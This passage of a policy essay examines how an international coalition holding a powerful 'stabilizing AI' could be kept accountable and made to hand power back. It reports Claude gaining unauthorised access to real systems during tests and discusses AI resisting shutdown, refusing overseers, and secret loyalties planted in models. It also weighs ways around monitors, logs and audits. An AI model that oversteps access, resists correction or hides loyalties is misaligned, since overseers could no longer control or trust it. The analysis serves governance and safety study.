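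Even a perfect chip could not detect what its owner wanted the results for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches for flaws in a computer system, either to repair them or to exploit them. *Resourced Authority* also relies on people outside the chip to judge whether an AI has caused harm. A stabilizing AI might do much the same calculations to break into a hospital as to break into a forbidden data centre. The founders could require six governments to sign every list of targets, but those governments would then have to find out, perhaps within hours, whether the targets were what they were said to be.

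## Accountability: keeping the AI and its holders answerable

Governments that approve a list of targets also need to learn afterwards what the AI did to them. An accountable coalition would settle in advance who must explain the AI's actions, to whom, on what evidence, and with what penalty if the explanation is not good enough.

Suppose the holders of a stabilizing AI believe a data centre is training a forbidden model, so the AI shuts it down, but the computers were running a hospital. The AI and the people who directed it would answer for the shutdown in different ways.

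| | The stabilizing AI | The people directing it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain? | The AI can give reasons for its choice, though they may not be what actually produced it | The official who gave the order and those who approved it |
| To whom? | Its operators, and outside engineers who can examine it | Courts, the members' parliaments and the country they attacked |
| On what evidence? | Its weights, its training data and a record of its actions | Their orders, and the intelligence they relied on |
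| With what penalty? | Retraining, fewer permissions or shutdown | Dismissal, prosecution or losing control of the AI |

Officials could blame the AI for choosing badly, and its engineers could blame the officials for a careless order. The coalition can prevent this by naming one person who answers for each attack, whatever the AI advised. An official who fears dismissal has a reason to check the target's address. Shutting down an AI stops it from repeating a mistake, but nobody should rely on the threat of shutdown to make it careful, because an AI that acted to avoid being shut down would be dangerous for that reason alone.

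The coalition needs to keep both the AI and the officials who control it answerable, because an honest official can do little good with an AI that secretly serves someone else, and a corrupt one can misuse an AI that obeys perfectly.

### Five safeguards and how to defeat them

Forethought's coup report recommends safeguards against openly loyal AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access. These are meant for companies and national governments, so some suit an enforcing coalition better than others. Forethought's researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, and they offer a response in each case.

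The first proposed safeguards are rules. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, illegal hacking or planting loyalties in other systems. The rules would go into the "model spec", a document that describes how a model should behave, and into the contracts under which governments buy AI. Orders to military systems would pass through several officers or need several approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones. A more speculative rule would stop autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens.

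A leader could rewrite these rules, exploit an unclear law or use a copy of the model without such training. Forethought answers that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Developers could also avoid making unrestricted copies, or keep them behind a system that records every use and requires several people's permission. The weak point is retraining, because technical staff do it routinely in their research and it can remove a model's rules. Contracts would also do little to restrain a coalition that trained its own AI, because it would be both the buyer and the supplier.

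Audits are meant to catch secret loyalties. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history. In a 2025 experiment that the coup report cites, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

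Developers can also make a loyalty harder to plant. Different teams could control different stages of training, and several people could review all the code. Straight after training, developers could compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several places. If the weights still match the fingerprint a year later, nobody has altered them since, although someone may have planted a loyalty during training.

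A chief executive with better AI than the auditors could still hide an AI's secret loyalty from them. Forethought therefore proposes giving auditors and several teams of employees the same AI research tools as the executives. Another team would try to plant a secret loyalty in an AI to test whether the safeguards caught it. If a company refused to give outsiders full access, its own staff could carry out a full audit alongside a more limited external one. This would be a much weaker check, because the internal auditors would work for the person they were investigating.

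If auditors use a company's AI, its loyalties may bias their audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, and includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the company's AI. Claude may well catch mistakes, but its review can't show whether Claude itself is loyal.

Logs would help detect misuse that looks innocent when each request is viewed alone. Someone planning a coup might ask an AI for legal research, lobbying advice or a list of software flaws, all of which have lawful uses. Forethought wants AI projects to record such work, look for patterns later, and compare what people asked for with their official duties. Projects that used a lot of computing power would need more approvals and closer review.

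A leader could alter the logs or appoint friendly reviewers. Forethought would share the logs with several trusted bodies and have the AI alert outsiders if anyone asked it to help with a coup. But reviewing logs afterwards helps mainly when a plotter needs many harmful answers from the AI. In an army, one harmful answer might be enough, so Forethought's researchers would keep AI systems out of the military until the systems are far more robust. A stabilizing AI has the same problem, because a single attack could black out a city. Its holders would need to get approval before each attack as well as log it afterwards.

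Companies can also overlook records they aren't trying to hide. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff noticed only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no others as serious. Preparing the records for an outside group evidently made them more complete, though Anthropic still ran the search itself.

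Sharing access to AI would stop one person from having an adviser or a weapon that nobody else could match. Where possible, Forethought would give the public access to AI that is good at political strategy. Otherwise, employees, auditors and legislators from several parties should have the same access as the head of state. Forethought would give hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and would have several government bodies oversee military research without spreading the results widely.

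A leader could cut off this access in the name of national security, or give others too little computing power to get the model's best results. Forethought replies that such changes would hurt other powerful people, who might be strong enough to resist them. People who cannot have a tool should at least be able to monitor its use. An enforcing coalition would often have to limit others to monitoring a disabler, because every extra copy could be stolen. The coalition could share a detector much more freely.

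The last safeguard is to use several suppliers. If one company supplied all of an army's robots, one hidden loyalty could turn the whole force against the government. Several manufacturers would not be enough if they all relied on the same AI model, so Forethought wants the AI to come from separate projects as well. The rival systems could then monitor each other.

A leader could defeat this by merging the projects. Forethought advises governments not to merge them unless they must do so to reduce other dangers. If governments do merge them, Forethought recommends licensing several organisations to adapt and sell the resulting AI, and having legislators, courts and preferably allies oversee the project. A coalition that bans all rival AI has already removed the other suppliers. It could have two teams build separate systems, one to propose targets and the other to check them, but both teams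 would work for the same leaders.

Staff may notice problems that all these safeguards miss. For an American government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff to raise safety concerns. Someone would have to resolve each complaint, and a representative could present it so that the person who made it stays anonymous. Urgent warnings could go through something like CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1959, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A leader could silence staff by replacing them with AI, so Forethought wants employees to keep their influence even after AI can do their jobs.

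The paper also expresses the hope that many leaders are opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. This is plausible for a company director who happens to end up with a powerful AI, but less reassuring for an enforcing coalition, because its leaders would have the opportunity from their first day in office.

### Whether the AI should refuse

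Soldiers and officials can stop a ruler by refusing illegitimate orders. An AI that took over their work could preserve this check if it also refused such orders.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training instructs Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it fairly or through fraud and coercion, whether they are acting openly, and whether courts, elections and a free press can still check them. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy is one of the few things Claude must never do.

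An obvious coup would fail all three tests. An enforcing coalition is a harder case because it might act under a treaty and have good reasons to keep its targets secret, while the people it attacked had no court to complain to. It is hard to predict what an AI with these principles would do if such a coalition gave it an order. The constitution also covers only general-use Claude models. A stabilizing AI would be a specialised system, and its holders would write its principles.

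Whether an AI refuses also depends on what it believes is happening. In all four of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, so the incidents are weak evidence about those safeguards. But a coalition official could deliberately mislead an AI in the same way, by describing a real hospital as a practice target.

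Someone could also split an attack into harmless-looking tasks, or retrain the AI until it stopped refusing. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to test models in a very wide range of coup scenarios, including unusual cases that the rules might not cover. If these tests show that a model can't reliably resist manipulation, developers should deploy it more cautiously.

A serious objection is that an AI that can refuse its overseers may do so when they are right. A misaligned AI might treat an order to shut down as illegitimate, and a well-meaning one could misread the law. Anthropic's constitution is meant to prevent this. It allows Claude to decline to take part and explain why, but not to lie, sabotage the work or escape to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. If supporting appropriate human oversight conflicts with Claude's other ethical judgements, oversight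 generally comes first, because training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

That is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the holders free to retrain an AI that refuses them. Its refusal would delay them and might alert someone else, who would then have to act. Letting the AI send warnings outside the project, as Forethought suggests, would make it harder for the holders to retrain it quietly. But a false or forged warning could start a crisis between the members, so recipients would need a way to check it.

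Refusal carries a further risk when the AI's job is to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a stabilizing AI receives 200 proper orders and one improper order, and has a 95 per cent chance of judging each one correctly. It would probably block the improper order, but it would also refuse about ten proper ones, any of which could concern the project that ends in disaster. The coalition could send every refusal to a second group of officials, who could quickly confirm a proper order. This works only if whoever gave the order doesn't control the second group.

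### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outsiders already review powerful AI projects, and METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how well this works. In October, three METR researchers reviewed the claim in Anthropic's Risk Report that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

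Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

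METR had much more access for its next assessment, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training runs, and kept sole control of their methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

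Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anyone deciding how urgently to limit AI would want to check these findings.

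The public can check only some of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason if the danger is a race to build powerful AI, but an enforcing coalition could give much the same reason for hiding its evidence about a forbidden project, and outsiders could not tell whether it was sincere.

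Anthropic had withheld less earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models, and saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies redacted almost nothing else that was important to its conclusions. Anthropic did not necessarily become more secretive, since the reviews addressed different questions and the speed of its research may be a more valuable secret. Still, a party under review will usually be most reluctant to publish the important evidence.

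An inside reader can at least catch differences between the private and public accounts. The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

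The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may not have caused the change, but an earlier one did lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic was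 expected to revise the public version.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Cotra says this would let companies copy one another's safety methods, bring in scientists who gain much less from rapid progress, and help people tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could disagree with the evaluators' judgement. The November assessment did not fully meet this standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

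Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Some METR employees also have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

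Gyges is right about authority, and a bank's supervisors have legal powers. But METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly, which a captured auditor would probably avoid. Through its reviews, METR is good at getting explanations and reasonably good at telling the public how far to trust them. It can't penalise Anthropic by fining it or stopping it from using a model.

Without a penalty, the company under review can also change the rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's new safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Perhaps it was, but a coalition could use the same argument to abandon a promise to attack only dangerous AI projects.

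### Auditors by the end of December

The White House's September accord could make outside audits routine. On 3 December, the White House announced that the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

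The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. A company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, and an auditor who hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure. Yet having auditors at six companies would be better than occasional reviews by one small nonprofit, especially if the auditors published enough for people to compare them.

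The US government can impose real penalties on AI companies. In June, without needing an auditor's report, it made Anthropic suspend access to two models. But the United States would probably belong to any enforcing coalition, and perhaps lead it, so outsiders could not rely on the US government to punish the coalition's misconduct.

Non-members could appoint some of the auditors instead, and the coalition could send the auditors its records automatically, so officials could not choose what to hand over. The auditors' findings would have more effect if the countries that held keys to the AI agreed to withhold their signatures whenever the auditors could not see the evidence. The coalition's leaders would then lose the use of the AI if they hid the coalition's records. They could still deceive the auditors with false records, and an emergency would give them an excuse to demand the signatures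 first and promise the evidence later.

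## Time limits and handing power back

A coalition could pass every audit and still keep its powers long after anyone needed them. The usual remedy is a sunset provision, a rule that ends a power on a set date or when a set condition is met, unless someone renews it.

An expiry date could apply to the limit on dangerous AI, to the coalition's right to enforce that limit, or to both. If only the right to enforce expires, states can keep the limit and police it with ordinary inspectors. If the limit expires too, anyone would be allowed to build the dangerous AI that the coalition was formed to prevent.

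### Three kinds of sunset

| Kind | Who decides that the moment has come | What happens the day after |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, such as 1 January 2040 | Nobody, because the calendar settles it | The powers end, even if the danger hasn't |
| A condition, such as proof that advanced AI is safe | Whoever judges the evidence | If the judges accept the proof, the powers end. If they don't, nothing changes |
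| Expiry unless renewed, for example every two years | Whoever has a vote on renewal | The powers continue if enough voters agree, and end if they refuse or cannot agree |

A fixed date is the hardest to argue with, but whoever chooses it has to guess how long the danger will last.

A condition fits the purpose better than a time limit. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until developers could build superintelligence without catastrophic risks. But no experiment can show that every future system will be safe, so a cautious judge could always ask for more evidence. Judges whose jobs depended on the coalition would be tempted to keep asking, while a company that wanted to start building would say too early that the condition had been met. The coalition could reduce both problems by publishing in advance what evidence would be enough and letting outsiders judge it.

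If the coalition's powers expire unless renewed, no one has to guess in advance when they should end or define what counts as safe. The burden falls on people who want the powers to continue, but the rule restrains the coalition only if people outside it cast the deciding votes on renewal.

### The AI Nanny's 200 years

Goertzel would build a time limit into the AI Nanny by giving it a fixed goal of handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He calls the number "somewhat arbitrary" and says he picked it for convenience. When people asked what would happen afterwards, he replied that he had no idea and that the 200 years were meant for finding out.

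Power would therefore pass to another machine, and would return to people only if they had arranged for that in the meantime. The handover also conflicts with the Nanny's other goals, because its successor would have to be smarter than it is. The Nanny must block any technology that threatens its mission, and Goertzel expects it to detect and stop anyone who tries to build a smarter AI. If the founders could approve one project as the successor, anyone who obtained that authority could use it to take over, while if the Nanny chose the successor itself, people would have to accept its choice.

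The Nanny's inhibition against defying a strong majority of humans could also conflict with its goal of handing over power, for example if most people were frightened of its successor in year 199. Goertzel admits that imprecise goals are a tough problem with no perfect solution. He relies partly on the Nanny's willingness to listen when thoughtful people tell it that it has misunderstood.

Everyone who set the system up would normally be dead after two centuries. But the Nanny is also supposed to help abolish involuntary death, so its builders might still be alive and unwilling to give up control of it.

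### Five years after AGI, or 2045

Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project has a much shorter limit. Its arrangements are interim, and the members must make definitive ones within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought's reason, given in its note on world government, is that designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. Soares similarly wanted whoever stabilized the world to leave the large questions for later.

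If AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. But someone has to decide that AGI has arrived, and Forethought's definition requires the AI to do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An expert committee would settle doubtful cases, though the draft doesn't say who would appoint it. A project that wanted more time could point to some job that people still did more cheaply. If it persuaded the committee every year, the interim period would last until the fixed date of 2045, fifteen years instead of five. The fixed date is useful because it prevents further delay of this kind.

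More seriously, the draft has no fallback if the talks fail. The interim terms would presumably continue, so the United States would keep 52 per cent of the equity and have little reason to hurry. Members with two-thirds of the votes could also amend the treaty to move the date. Even successful talks might produce terms that favoured the same countries, because the clause requires members to make a new arrangement but not to give up any power.

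### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Forethought borrowed the interim clause from Intelsat, the satellite organisation it used as a model for the whole project. Intelsat is a rare case where a dominant country agreed to share control later and then did so.

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success, and in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide system, Intelsat, with other countries. According to Forethought's history, the United States and European governments both expected the American lead to shrink. The United States wanted control early, when the choice of satellite type would matter most. European governments accepted this in return for a promise to renegotiate when their position would be stronger.

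*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains the text of the 1964 deal. Its annex gives the United States 61 per cent of the votes, compared with 60.1 per cent in Forethought's account. The higher figure fits the American guarantee better. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, reducing every existing member's share in proportion, so the United States would keep at least 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent. If it had started with 60.1 per cent, its share could have fallen just below half.

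The agreement also required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented "all shades of opinion". The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim terms would remain in effect until new ones replaced them, even if the members missed that date.

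The United States at first offered to give up little. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, records the 1967 US proposal to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present" and to add an annual assembly of members, which would have little importance. The moment of transfer was also unclear. COMSAT noted in *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft for the American delegation, that the interim agreements did not settle when the definitive ones would count as in force.

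The conference opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation and chaired the negotiations, describes them in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had expected to finish in one meeting, and President Nixon thought the end of the year would allow enough time, but the negotiations took 27 months. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises, and the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971.

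That text, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), came into force on 12 February 1973, a little over three years late, and the United States kept the terms that favoured it until then.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, and never less than 50.6% | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
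| Important decisions, if members could not agree unanimously | A majority, plus 12.5 points from other members on fourteen subjects | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consulting Intelsat |

The United States lost its automatic veto. With 40 per cent of the votes, it could still deny the others a two-thirds majority, but they could overrule it if all but three governors agreed. It therefore needed the support of three other governors to be sure of blocking a decision.

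The United States could have refused to accept any of this. The new terms needed approval from two-thirds of the members, and those members had to hold two-thirds of the votes. The United States had more than half the votes, so the other members could not have replaced the interim terms without its consent.

Washburn thought COMSAT accepted the change because its managers saw that it was inevitable. Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks, and the newcomers did not want one country to run the organisation. The United States needed them as customers and partners. It had also founded Intelsat partly to win friends during the Cold War, and keeping control would have undermined that aim.

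But the United States gave up less than the voting figures suggest. The treaty did not cover satellite systems built solely for national security. The United States also had the rockets, and the State Department's record of talks with a European minister shows that American officials would not promise in advance to launch a satellite that Intelsat had objected to. Intelsat's objections to rival systems were only recommendations, because the negotiators had decided against sanctions. By 1985 American regulators had approved private systems that might compete with Intelsat. Washburn warned that the United States could go ahead with these systems even if Intelsat found that they would cause it serious economic harm.

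Intelsat shows that a powerful country can keep a promise to share control of a valuable technology. But satellites did not let their owners disarm anyone, and the American lead was shrinking by the time the United States had to keep its promise. An AGI project's lead might grow fastest in the five years after AGI. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to increase.

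### Who could make the coalition stop

If the coalition's leaders ignore the date, someone else must be able to make them stop. But a stabilizing AI exists to prevent anyone else from building an AI of comparable power, so the better it works, the fewer people can enforce its retirement. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce a commitment against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

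The coalition could build the limit into the AI, so that it stops working on the set date even if its holders want to keep using it. This protects against leaders who put off the decision. But leaders who controlled the training process could remove the limit, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI a goal that reliably survives for decades. A limit in the hardware, such as chips that need fresh permission to run, depends less on the AI's goals, though someone still has to withhold the permission.

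Stopping one AI also doesn't take away its holders' power. They would still have the data centres, the engineers who trained it, and perhaps an undeclared copy. They could show inspectors that one machine no longer held the AI, but couldn't prove that no other copy existed. A time limit therefore has to cover the chips as well as the model.

Split keys would give the decision to several governments. If six of nine founders had to approve each renewal, any four could end the arrangement by doing nothing. The founders could also make renewal harder each time by requiring more approvals. Suppose each founder has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to any renewal. With a fixed requirement of six, the powers would have about a 97 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. If the requirement rose by one each time, from six to nine, the chance would be about 28 per cent.

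This would work much better against one ambitious member than against a coalition whose members all wanted to stay in charge. Nine governments that benefited from the AI might keep renewing it for a century. Giving some keys to countries outside the coalition would help, if those countries could refuse to renew it without losing access to chips or medicines.

The remaining possibility is to keep other states strong enough to enforce the date for handing power back. They could retain their armies, nuclear deterrents and parts of the chip supply chain, which would put them in a position similar to that of the other members of Intelsat. This suits a coalition that only detects forbidden projects and relies on governments to close them. It is much less suitable for a coalition with a disabler, because any state strong enough to enforce the date could also defy the limit on AI before then.

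Outsiders will probably have the most leverage before the AI is finished, when the coalition still needs their chips, money or approval. They should use it to settle what happens if later talks fail. For instance, Forethought's treaty could automatically cut the American vote to 40 per cent at the deadline unless the members had agreed otherwise. The United States would then lose by delaying, whereas under Intelsat's interim terms it gained. Enforcing the new voting shares would still require keys or chips, because a government ready to ignore the deadline would also ignore the vote.

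### What emergency powers have done in practice

Nobody has tried to retire a stabilizing AI, but governments have often taken extra powers in an emergency and promised to return them.

In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a crisis such as an invasion. The dictator held office for at most six months. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated the enemy and resigned on his sixteenth day in office. The story may be partly legend, but for about three centuries dictators seem to have given up power when they should.

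Then in 82 BC Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own army, became dictator without a time limit. He eventually resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and only assassination removed him. The soldiers of the early Republic were mostly farmers who went home after a campaign, while Sulla's and Caesar's men relied on their general for land and money. The six-month limit had worked as long as a dictator who overstayed would have had few people to command. An AI that replaced soldiers would put the people who controlled it in a stronger position than Caesar's.

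Emergency powers can last for decades when the person who holds them can also renew them, as American national emergencies show. Under a 1976 law, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has extended the emergency. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress did not reach the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

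After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave some surveillance powers expiry dates and left their renewal to Congress. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, traces three powers with expiry dates, two from that act and one from 2004. One let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage case. Another let them keep wiretapping a suspect who changed phones, and the third allowed surveillance of foreign terrorists with no known links to a group.

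All three were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them at least eight times, once for only about five weeks. They lasted until March 2020, so the powers from 2001 were in force for more than eighteen years instead of four.

The deadlines did have some effect. In 2013, leaks revealed that the National Security Agency had been using the first power to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress could not agree, and they lapsed for a day before it restored them with new limits. A renewal vote can give critics a chance to win reforms, but Congress had extended the powers at least six times before the public knew about the bulk collection. An enforcing coalition that kept its targets secret would probably win its early renewals just as easily.

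Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that these countries were 59 per cent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they explain that they matched measures of democracy from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, with two lists of declared emergencies. They also allowed for differences in economic development and inequality.

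A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, covers the same number of countries over the same years but puts the increase at 75 per cent, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how the researchers measure it. Both figures are relative increases. If 5 in 100 democracies would have declined in ordinary times, the two estimates imply that about 8 or 9 in 100 would decline under an emergency, so most would still not decline.

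The comparison also doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A war or economic collapse could lead to both, and a leader who already planned to weaken the courts might declare an emergency as a convenient first step. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* summarises a study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey that links emergencies to faster democratic decline. According to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, in March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19, and made some reporting about the disease punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament withdrew that law in June, but the government later declared new emergencies, including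 one in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. A coalition could do the same by citing another threat when the original one faded.

South Korea is the encouraging case. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to get past the police and, within hours, voted to end it. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force against them, and Yoon gave way and later lost his office.

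In all these countries, someone outside the executive still had some power, whether a legislature, an army that might disobey, or voters who could choose another government. Time limits would therefore probably work less well against a coalition that had replaced its soldiers and officials with AI. These cases are a better guide to a coalition that still depends on people and on its members' parliaments.

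### Limits that end while the danger remains

A sunset clause can also end a measure while the problem it addresses remains. The American surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 although terrorism had not ended. The House of Representatives had passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, but Congress could not agree on wider ones, as the digital-rights group EFF explains. The New START nuclear treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which ran out in February 2026, when the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads.

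With AI, even a short lapse in the coalition's powers could do lasting harm. Everyone would know the expiry date in advance, so a government that wanted a forbidden system could build the data centre, buy the chips and wait. A company with a dangerous model in storage could publish its weights on the first day. If the coalition regained its powers a week later, it could punish the company but could not recover every copy.

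As with expiring rules for chips, a government whose signature was needed could threaten to cause a gap unless it received concessions. The coalition's leaders could also use the threat of a gap against their critics, by refusing any reform and blaming the critics for any catastrophe that followed.

The American law had a grandfather clause. Liu notes that the expired powers still applied to investigations that had begun, and to possible offences that had taken place, before the deadline. A coalition could likewise be allowed to finish shutting down projects it had already identified. The exception would have to list those projects by name before the deadline. Otherwise officials could describe each new target as part of an old investigation and keep using the powers indefinitely.

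A better protection is to keep the limit on AI in force and let only the most dangerous enforcement tools expire quickly. Permission to use a disabler might last six months and permission to use a blocker two years, while permission to use a detector that reads only electricity records could last longer. A failed renewal vote would then end the use of one tool rather than all of them.

Someone must also be ready to take over. Intelsat's definitive agreement gave the members a year to begin studying how to run the system without COMSAT, four years to report and five to adopt a structure. The new director general had to start work by the end of 1976, more than two years before COMSAT's contract ran out. Similarly, a coalition could train human inspectors while its AI was still running, and test whether they found the same forbidden projects as the AI. If they missed many, the coalition would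 have an honest reason to ask for more time, and the governments voting on its request could examine the test results.

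## Agreements among rivals without a single enforcer

A coalition is more likely to give up power on time if someone else can make it do so. Some plans therefore have no dominant enforcer. They leave several powers able to stop one another's AI projects, so that each keeps to the limit because it expects the others to act if it cheats.

This balance can fail if the strongest powers combine against everyone else, or if one of them gets so far ahead that the others can no longer stop it.

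### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs the least cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. MAIM is the threat of coercion, one of Belfield's three responses to a rival's AI, made by every great power at once.

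The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence is a threat to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that this threat can work even if the victim would never learn who was responsible.

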